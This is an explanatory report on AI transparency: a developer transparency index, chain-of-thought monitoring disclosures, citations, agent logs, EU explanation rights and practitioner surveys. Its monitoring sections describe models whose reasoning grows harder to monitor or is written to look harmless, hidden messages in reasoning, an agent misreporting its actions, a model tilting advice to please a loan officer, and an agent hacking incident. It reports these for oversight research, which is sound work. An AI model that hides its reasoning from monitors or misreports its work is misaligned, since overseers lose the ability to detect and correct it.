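Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the index team compiled the other six from public material with help from an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and it missed information that the team had found on eight. Ordinary customers will probably overlook more than these specialists, who spent weeks searching. Two team members then scored each report independently. They disagreed on 138 of the 1,300 scores and settled those by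 discussion. Companies had a week to respond initially to their draft scores, and the exchanges that followed raised scores by almost ten points on average.

The final average was just over 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The table gives the percentage of available points that five of the companies earned on some topics.

| Topic | IBM | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | xAI | Average of all 13 |
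|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Computing power and energy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 11 | 26 |
| Basic facts about the model | 100 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 38 |
| Risks | 100 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 32 |
| Safeguards in the model | 80 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 37 |
| Rules on acceptable use | 80 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 69 |

OpenAI's column, like its later system card, contains a good deal about risks and safeguards and almost nothing about ingredients. The pattern is nearly reversed for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its model's weights. Downloadable weights do not reveal the training data, however. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

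Missing information about training data also makes companies' published test results harder to trust. No company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions may score well without having the ability being tested. Outsiders can also rarely repeat the tests. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to rerun them, and only IBM did so for evaluations of risk.

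Wan and colleagues accept that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may treat their computing resources as a competitive advantage. But they attribute much of the variation to choice, since IBM earned every point on ingredients while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's example may not apply to every company, because IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and a developer that has spent far more has more to protect.

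The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and altered, split or merged older ones to make the other 36. Some became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. The companies changed as well, and the two lowest scorers were new to the index. In 2024, 14 companies had also written their own reports, and information first made public there accounted for much of that year's high average.

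These changes make it hard to interpret drops in individual companies' scores, such as Meta's from 60 to 31 or Mistral's loss of 37 points. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score remained among the highest.

A high score is also limited evidence of openness, because a developer can earn some points by admitting that it lacks a piece of information and naming the company that holds it. The scores also describe models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the two companies have since replaced several times.

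### Visible reasoning

A product can show the user all of a model's chain of thought, a summary of it or none of it. Anyone who downloads and runs a model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read its full chain of thought, although a deployer that builds a service on the model may hide the text from its customers. When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer decides how much of the text others can see.

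One of the index's indicators measures whether users can see this intermediate text. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM all met it in 2025, since they earned full marks on the group of four indicators that includes it. Mistral earned no points in that group.

Outside researchers also want the raw text. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind only a partial mark for third-party access. A typical reason for a partial mark is that the developer supplies summaries instead of the full reasoning. Developers have some legitimate reasons to withhold the text. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

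Suppose a loan officer asks a language model to review an application, and part of its reasoning reads, "The officer seems to expect a refusal, so I'll emphasise the short credit history." A summary of that reasoning might read, "Considered income and credit history," which is accurate but omits the sentence that would have made the officer distrust the advice.

Summaries can also hide changes in how a model writes. The reasoning of some models has drifted away from ordinary English towards odd, compressed phrasing, and readers cannot see this when a second model has turned the reasoning into fluent prose. In an October 2026 report on a misbehaving agent, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning, so readers can check one against the other. Outsiders who have only a summary also cannot run tests that require the exact words. One such test looks for hidden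 messages by rewording the reasoning, keeping its apparent meaning, and checking whether the model then performs worse.

Even the complete text may misrepresent the model's computation, but a reader who has it can compare it with the model's answer and actions.

### What developers publish about monitoring

Developers use automated monitors to read reasoning text and flag signs of misconduct. Davies and Bearman, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that this works only if five conditions hold. Complex tasks must require the model to reason in writing. The text must be readable and must reflect the model's actual computation. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must reveal more than watching the model's actions alone. Davies and Bearman chose at least one measure for each condition from 21 candidates, then checked what the three companies had disclosed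 up to mid-October 2026.

| Disclosure sought | What the companies provide | Mark for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning, and details of the model's architecture | Limited access under agreed terms | Partial |
| Readability, scored from 0 to 4 | Google DeepMind reports a similar score; Anthropic and OpenAI use other measures | Partial |
| A set of tests for faithfulness | Anthropic and OpenAI run different tests; Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety reports | Partial |
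| Share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Results from different test scenarios, with no common benchmark | Partial |
| Improvement from reading the reasoning | Comparisons with and without access to it | Full |

To illustrate the last measure, uplift, suppose testers stage 100 attempts at sabotage. A monitor that sees only the model's actions catches 60, and one that also reads the reasoning catches 85, so the reasoning adds 25 detections. If a later model's reasoning raised the count only from 60 to 65, it would contribute much less to safety, even if it were just as long and easy to read.

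OpenAI first included uplift in a standard release in March 2026, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. All three companies received full marks, but their results are not comparable because each uses its own tasks and measures. Most of the figures also come from the companies' private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat without the raw reasoning. However, developers taking part in a METR pilot assessment shared raw reasoning from their internal models, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access where a specific safety question justifies it.

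Architecture is harder to check. Press reports said that GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning internally before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Such a model could still produce pages of readable reasoning while doing important work that the text doesn't show, so Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to see architectural details as well as the text. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share such details when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but it worries about leaks.

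OpenAI reported a substantial drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, and Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes by studying two abilities: solving problems without written reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read, and controlling what the reasoning text contains, which could let a model deliberately write something harmless. Better underlying models and some architectural changes increase the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

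Disclosure let outsiders see the decline but did not stop it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its results, which drew criticism from the press and a US senator. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough.

### Citations

Chatbots that search the web or a company's files often attach links to their answers. The software retrieves passages that seem relevant, adds them to the user's question and has the model write a reply citing them. If a borrower asks whether a lender must give reasons for a refusal, the chatbot might answer "yes" and link to Regulation B. The borrower can then check the answer against the regulation without access to the model. Few other explanation features give ordinary users something they can test on their own.

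A single accuracy rate for citations can mislead. Suppose an answer makes ten claims and attaches a link to eight of them, and six of the linked pages support their claims. Then 75% of the links are accurate, but the reader can use them to verify only 60% of the claims. A chatbot could raise the first figure by citing less often, so a useful evaluation has to include both figures.

A page can also support a claim without having caused the model to make it. The model may have learned the rule about refusals during training and would have given the same answer if the search had failed. A retrieved page may also have shaped the answer without appearing among the links. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) points out that explaining a system that retrieves evidence requires tracing how that evidence influenced the output. It cautions against using displays of the model's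 "attention", the internal weights that govern how much each word draws on the others, for this purpose, because they are not generally a faithful explanation. A supporting page may be enough for a borrower who only wants to know the law, but an auditor trying to find out why a chatbot gives bad advice also needs a record of everything it retrieved.

### Agent logs

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. Its log, also called a trace, records those steps in order. Suppose an airline's agent has to move a passenger to a flight on 14 June. It reads the request correctly but writes "4 June" in its working notes at the third step, searches for flights on that date and books one at the ninth. The log would show that the error entered at the third step, while a feature score for the final booking would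 show only that the date mattered a great deal.

Chaduvula and colleagues formalize the difference between classifiers and agents. An ordinary classifier turns an input x into an output y = f(x), and SHAP or LIME can score the parts of x. An agent's run is a sequence (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, … s_T), where s is the agent's internal state, a is its action and o is what it observes in return. Success depends on the whole sequence. A score for a single step means little unless the reader knows which other actions were available and what the agent had recorded up to that point.

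They then compared the two kinds of explanation. On an ordinary classification task, the attribution methods ranked features consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. For agents, they used two sets of test tasks, one of them simulating airline customer service. A separate language model, which was not told whether the run had succeeded, read each log and marked whether the agent had broken rules such as choosing the right tool or keeping its notes consistent. Attribution methods could show which kinds of behaviour went with success across many runs, but only the log readings could reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run. Inconsistent notes, like the wrong date in the airline example, were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and were associated with a 49 per cent lower probability of success.

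The comparison gives good reason to use logs to find faults, but it is weaker evidence about what causes failures. Difficult tasks may produce both muddled notes and failure, and the judge, also a language model, can misread a log.

Readers can also use logs to check an agent's stated reasoning. If an agent writes "I have confirmed the price with the customer" and the log contains no such message, a reader can see the discrepancy without examining the model's internals. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes a method that works from the log alone, so an investigator could apply it to agents built on different models. The log has to be complete, including the results the agent received, because flight prices and web pages change and an investigator who reruns a task months later may get different ones.

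Someone also has to read the logs or set up a monitor to do so. After a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor was not running at the time.

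## What the law makes operators explain, and what studies of compliance found

Companies decide most of what goes into a system card or an advertising notice. In the European Union (EU), organisations have less choice when a system helps to decide whether someone gets a loan, a job or a phone contract, because three EU laws may allow the person to demand an explanation. Which of these laws the person can use depends largely on how much of the decision the organisation automated.

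### The GDPR and a refused phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. To enable them to do this, Article 15(1)(h) requires the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how to use the personal data, to provide on request "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

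The GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation but is not binding, so lawyers long disagreed about whether a right to one existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question on 27 February 2025.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman identified as CK. A mobile operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the scoring company to explain its logic. The company challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder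 to understand. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had done enough, although it had sent her nothing new. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU what "meaningful" information had to contain.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that CK receive the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, her own value on every factor, and the intervals within which different data are assigned the same value. She would also get a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation's accuracy.

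The CJEU held that the company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet that standard. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

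Suppose the invented bank, operating under the GDPR, automatically refuses the applicant with a recorded income of £20,000 and a short credit history. It could explain that it would have approved the same application with an income of £30,000. If the applicant really earns £30,000 and a clerk typed the wrong figure, this explanation shows that the mistake mattered. The applicant could find the mistake in the copy of their data that Article 15 separately entitles them to. Together, the explanation and the data would give them a good case for reversing the decision.

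The words "actually applied" also in effect require explanations to be faithful, so a letter that merely sounds plausible would not satisfy them. But the Vienna court had worried that companies could send false explanations if nobody could check them. The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the discrepancy between the good score and the refusal, but it did not give CK the expert's comparison list or a general right to test the company's explanation herself.

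When a company says that an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law rules out a blanket exclusion like the one in an Austrian statute, which as a rule denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. This procedure takes the decision away from the organisation claiming secrecy, but it is slow, and few people would go through it over a phone contract, as CK did. More than five years passed between CK's victory in October 2019 and the CJEU's judgment, after which the case still had to return to Vienna.

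### When a score is itself a decision

It was the operator that refused CK, using Dun & Bradstreet's assessment. This division of work could leave a customer with nobody to ask for an explanation, since the operator doesn't know how the scoring works and the scoring company can say that it made no decision.

The CJEU dealt with this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring agency. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The agency that calculated the score then has to explain the logic behind it. The CJEU had paused CK's case to wait for this ruling.

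The test leaves out people whose scores have less influence on the decision. Suppose one bank refuses nearly everyone who scores below 0.50, while officers at another bank read the score alongside payslips and an interview, and often approve low scorers. The first bank draws strongly on the score but the second probably does not, so a customer refused by the second bank has a much weaker claim against the agency. That customer also cannot easily find out how much the score influenced the officer.

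### Decisions made with a system's help

The EU's AI Act and its new Consumer Credit Directive cover decisions in which a human took part. Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a "high-risk" system listed in an annex to the Act. These include systems for credit scoring, employment and education. Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure systems, although the annex lists them too. According to the text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give that person a clear and meaningful explanation of the decision's main elements and the AI system's role in it.

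That last item requires information about people as well as software. If a loan officer refuses an application after seeing a score of 0.20, the customer should learn whether the officer could have overruled the score and whether anything else affected the decision. SHAP or LIME can't supply this, because that information is in the bank's procedures and case file.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an analysis arguing that the article may have limited practical impact, both for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, sees more value in it. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86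 matters most for someone like the second bank's customer, whose refusal came from a human officer and so falls largely outside the GDPR right.

Borrowers now have a broader right under Article 18(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, which covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, however much a human contributed. The lender must explain the assessment on request, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Unlike the recipient of an American adverse-action notice, the consumer can also respond and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

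Other parts of Article 18 make the right easier to use. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer if it used automated processing, and how to contest the result. It must also keep the financial information it used in the assessment, so a wrong income figure should still be in its records when the consumer asks. CK might not have benefited, because an ordinary phone contract isn't usually a credit agreement.

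The AI Act has two further transparency duties. Article 13 requires developers, which the Act calls providers, to give deployers instructions that cover a high-risk system's purpose, capabilities and limits, and how to interpret its output. Article 50 requires disclosure that AI is in use, for example when someone talks to a chatbot or sees a deepfake. Neither duty gives anyone the reasons for a decision.

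| Provision | What triggers it | What is owed | Who owes it to whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A request about a solely automated decision with significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and consequences | Controller to affected person | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on a listed high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer to affected person | Applies since 2 August 2026 on paper, but with doubtful reach |
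| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A request about a credit assessment involving automated processing | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review | Lender to consumer | Applies since 20 November 2026, through national law |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Supply of a high-risk system | Instructions for use | Provider to deployer | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
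| AI Act, Article 50 | Contact with certain AI systems or their output | Disclosure or marking that AI is involved | Provider or deployer to the people exposed | Applies since 2 August 2026; marking rules for older generators since 2 December 2026 |

### What the postponement changed

The doubt about Article 86 comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. Lawmakers postponed the main rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated that month.

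The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which includes Article 13, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so it began to apply on the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change that date.

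A deployer still has two good arguments for refusing an explanation. The first is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed until December 2027. The second is a transitional clause for high-risk systems already on the market when those rules begin to apply. Operators of these systems come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this clause could exempt a bank from Article 86 indefinitely if it keeps using its 2026 credit model. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2030.

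The postponed rules also include a deployer's duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped to make a decision about them. Even if Article 86 applies, a rejected job applicant may not know that such a system was involved, and so may not ask for an explanation. Until the courts or lawmakers resolve these questions, the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive are a much more reliable legal basis for seeking one.

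### The deployer owes the explanation, but the vendor holds the evidence

Article 86 requires the bank or employer to explain the decision, even if it bought the system from a vendor. The Consumer Credit Directive and American credit law also place this duty on the lender. But the vendor usually holds the weights, the training data, the test results and the record of which version was running.

Suppose an employer buys a system that reads CVs and returns a score out of 100. A rejected applicant who scored 41 asks why. If the contract allows it, the employer can submit altered versions of the CV and see how the score changes, which is all LIME needs. This may fail for ordinary reasons. The vendor may have replaced the model since the rejection, so the same CV now scores 55. The system may combine the CV with the vendor's own data on universities or former employers, which the employer can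 neither see nor change. Or the vendor may return only "recommended" or "not recommended", so the employer can't see effects too small to change the result.

Article 13 will help less than its place in the Act suggests, because instructions for use describe how the system works in general, while the applicant wants to know about one score. The Act also requires the provider to write much more detailed technical documentation, but mainly for the authorities. For now, deployers have to use contracts to get what they need, including reasons for individual cases, stored inputs and version numbers. A large bank can insist on these terms more easily than a small employer buying a standard product.

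The SCHUFA ruling avoids this problem when a score effectively decides the outcome, because it places the duty to explain on the company that has the evidence. But as human involvement increases, the GDPR claim against that company weakens, and the customer has to rely more on a deployer that may be unable to answer. Adding genuine human review may therefore improve an organisation's decisions while making the score behind them harder to explain.

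### Matching explanation tools to the legal duties

None of these laws names a method, so engineers must decide whether SHAP, a rule or a counterfactual would comply. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to guide that choice by rating ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation includes only inputs that matter and whether it stays the same when the input barely changes. A legal expert on the team then judged which properties each part of the AI Act requires. For Article 86, these were grouped under the headings of faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. Properties that the law only partly requires got half weight, and each method's final score was its average across the headings.

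Applying their formula to their ratings gives these results for Article 86:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE, a counterfactual method | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for the duties to instruct deployers and to document the system. LIME scored low partly because it samples at random. The ranking gives a deployer a sensible reason to prefer SHAP to LIME, but it is weaker evidence of whether SHAP would satisfy the law.

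The ratings are the team's own judgements. ChatGPT drafted them, and the three researchers then changed every one after reviewing the literature. To test the ranking's stability, they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 but did not vary the ratings, which seem less certain. The scale is also generous, giving 0.20 to a method that lacks a property entirely. Sovrano and colleagues caution that a high score does not prove compliance, and that SHAP gets the full score for faithfulness only when software calculates its values exactly.

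In its judgment, the CJEU suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. Counterfactual methods do this directly, but SHAP, as the loan example showed, does not. The judgment concerns the GDPR, and a list of influential factors may fit Article 86's "main elements" better. Still, a bank that chose the top-ranked tool could have no good answer for a customer who wanted to contest the decision.

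In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues looked beyond the AI Act to data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. They found that each area of law needs explanations with different properties, and that existing methods do not fully meet those needs. Correctness was a particular weakness, which is a problem for a court that wants to know the principles "actually applied".

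### New York City's hiring law

New York City, which began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023, offers more evidence of how organisations behave under a transparency law. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates in advance. Employers don't have to tell rejected candidates why they were rejected, but the public can see how results compare between groups. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, for example, the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. American employment lawyers often treat anything below 0.80 as a warning sign.

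In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, which means fewer than one employer in 20 had published an audit.

The rest did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool meets this test, and outsiders cannot tell from a missing report whether the employer has no tool, has one that falls outside the rules or is ignoring them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fair by this measure, but employers with worse results also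 had an obvious incentive to conclude that the law did not cover them.

Employers can rely on an audit that the vendor commissioned, which makes evidence easier to obtain. They are still responsible for making sure the audit has been done, and its figures may come partly from other employers' applicants. The ratio could be 0.90 across a vendor's customers but much lower at a particular firm.

The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached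 the department. Candidates were also unlikely to complain about tools that employers had not disclosed to them.

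## Surveys and interviews: how practitioners use explanation tools

Before a lender or employer can explain a decision, someone on its staff or at its vendor has to choose an explanation tool, run it and judge the result. Several research teams have surveyed or interviewed people who do this work. The answers are good evidence of which tools people use, why they use them and what obstacles they face, but weak evidence of whether the explanations were correct, because respondents often had no way of knowing.

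In the most recent survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 43 people to describe a recent project. Nine had used only glass-box models, and the main results cover the other 34, who had used post-hoc methods. Twenty-four of the 34 worked in academia and only six in industry, so the results describe researchers better than they describe staff at banks or hospitals. The sample is also small. If 15 of the 34 (44.1 per cent) gave the same answer, the true figure for the whole profession could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 61 per cent, even with a random sample. This sample was not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been keener to take part.

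### Who the explanations are for

Feature attribution was the most common approach, used by 24 of the 34. Ten used concept-based explanations, which describe what a model has learned in terms of recognisable ideas, such as stripes in a picture. Nine used counterfactuals.

Interviews have produced similar findings. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, who often used SHAP and LIME to understand how their models worked. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people, ten in industry and five at universities, who build systems that process text, such as hate-speech detectors and tools that match CVs to jobs. Eight mentioned SHAP, seven mentioned LIME, and all 15 had used at least one of the two.

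In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) looked at who receives explanations. They interviewed about 20 data scientists whose teams did not use explanation tools, and asked about 30 people at some 20 organisations how they had deployed them. Engineers were the most common readers, and they mainly used explanations to find faults in a model before release. One company's model for detecting raised cheeks in videos of drivers relied on the mouth instead, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. Heat maps helped its engineers find such faults in single videos, but they could not inspect 100 million frames this way, and averaging the heat maps produced nothing meaningful.

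Some explanations reached loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. At financial institutions that used one company's credit-risk tools, analysts reviewed Shapley values before launch to check that the model relied on the same features a person would. Customer support staff could use the scores when they spoke to borrowers, but the borrowers did not see the explanations.

Organisations gave Bhatt and colleagues several reasons for keeping explanations from the people affected. The explanations often conflicted with the judgement of experts in the field. Some took too long to compute, and others might have revealed private information from the training data. Counterfactuals could describe changes nobody could make. One organisation in the insurance industry wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and often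 picked out the same highly unusual drivers for everyone.

In the 2026 survey, 21 of the 34 had intended their explanations for machine-learning specialists, 17 for experts in other fields and ten for non-experts. The audience may have widened since 2019, but the two samples are too different to compare, and an intended audience may never see the explanation. Practitioners may also use explanation techniques less often in live products than the surveys of explanation users suggest. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) reports 42 interviews about software quality, in which only one practitioner described using explanation techniques in production to make a system more trustworthy. Others may have done so without mentioning it, since the interviews covered many other subjects.

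### Trust, debugging and compliance

When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about goals, 20 of the 34 respondents wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug or improve a model. Finding and fixing a bug gives a developer some evidence that the explanation was useful, but increased trust does not, because a convincing explanation can increase trust even if it is false.

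Only three people (8.8 per cent) named compliance with regulations. That seems low given the duties on lenders and employers, but few academics have a regulator to satisfy. Financial organisations, by contrast, told Bhatt and colleagues that every model they deployed had to pass an internal audit, and they saw explanations as a way to test whether a model was sound. Of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed, seven, including some who worked in finance and on medical data, said explainability had been a main requirement of their projects. One said it could "remove the blockage" that arose when clients such as doctors were afraid to use a black box. Some of the industry interviewees wanted to comply with new laws such as the EU's AI Act but could not tell what those laws required.

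### Choosing a tool and checking its output

Most survey questions allowed several answers. The table compares the people who used post-hoc methods with the nine who used only glass-box models.

| Answer | Post-hoc users (34) | Glass-box users (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the method because it was easy to use or well documented | 18 (52.9%) | 5 (55.6%) |
| Chose it because it was popular | 16 (47.1%) | 4 (44.4%) |
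| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 10 (29.4%) | 6 (66.7%) |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 (44.1%) | 5 (55.6%) |
| Used a quantitative measure of correctness | 12 (35.3%) | 0 |
| Did not know how to check quality | 15 (44.1%) | 3 (33.3%) |
| Found that the method helped significantly | 15 (44.1%) | 7 (77.8%) |

People are less likely to misuse a tool with good documentation, so ease of use is a sensible reason to prefer one, but it does not help them choose between methods that give different answers. The 24 mentions of feature attribution covered 16 techniques. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that eight people said they had not known which method to choose, and nine had not known how to set its parameters. These settings can change the result, as LIME's kernel width did in the loan example.

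Academic research gives these practitioners limited help. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 77 per cent of the papers as proposing a new method and 11 per cent as including a user study. It classified only 18 per cent as mainly about feature attribution, the approach that most of the surveyed practitioners used.

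The team checked the language model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions about particular papers by hand, and agreed with it on 22 of them (88 per cent). That is barely one check for each of the 20 questions, too few to show how accurate any single figure is. Errors matter most when the true share is small. If the model had wrongly found a user study in one of every 20 papers that lacked one, the real share would be about 6 per cent, not 11. An error of that size would not change the main pattern. User studies are more common in some neighbouring fields. The same procedure found them in nearly 20 per cent of explainability papers from one computer-vision conference and one language-processing conference.

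Practitioners also lacked good ways to check the explanations they produced. Four of the 34 ran user studies, and 13 relied on sanity checks suited to their problem. Eight (23.5 per cent) did not check correctness. Five of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and the other three were unsure.

The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, measures plausibility better than faithfulness. An expert would probably have rejected the true explanation of the newsgroup classifier and accepted the false one in the invented bank's letter. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated expert judgement as the standard of truth for explanations. One organisation had found LIME's explanations counterintuitive, which could reflect a flaw in LIME, an odd model, or both.

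The same ambiguity affects complaints about the tools. Some practitioners in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* distrusted explanations that did not make sense to them. One noticed that explanations seemed to get worse as a model used more features, and another noticed the same as a model gained more parameters. A third chose a glass-box model for an application under regulatory constraints. With a glass-box model, there is no separate explanation to check against the model, which is probably why none of the nine glass-box users reported a quantitative measure. These users were also more satisfied, but nine people are too few to show that glass boxes work better, and these nine may have had easier problems.

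### Helpful but not sufficient

Fifteen of the 34 post-hoc users said the tools had helped significantly, and another 11 said they had helped moderately. Only one said they had not helped at all. The practitioners Dhaini and colleagues interviewed were much less positive, and 11 of the 15 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the two teams asked different questions. A developer who uses SHAP to discover that a model relies on a patient identification number will say that it helped, but may still find it insufficient if the hospital also wants a reliable reason for each patient's score. The samples also differ, and neither is large enough to show how satisfied practitioners are in general.

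The obstacles people describe are more consistent. Fifteen of the 34 found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users, and 13 had trouble fitting the tools into their existing work. Habiba and colleagues likewise heard that practitioners frequently had difficulty communicating with non-technical people and usually tailored their approach to particular groups. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), which reports interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, suggests why a standard explanation may not be enough. What counted as interpretable depended on a person's role, and colleagues worked it out together as a project progressed.

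Dhaini and colleagues also heard that some explanations took too long for real-time use and that some software libraries were no longer maintained. An engineer without medical training could produce an explanation of a model's decision about a medical text but not understand it. Interviewees also said that large language models were too large and complex for their usual methods. The interviews took place between December 2023 and September 2024, and most of the projects involved sorting text into categories. They therefore provide little evidence about how teams now inspect language models and agents, whose written reasoning and logs can also be examined.

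### Watching practitioners at work

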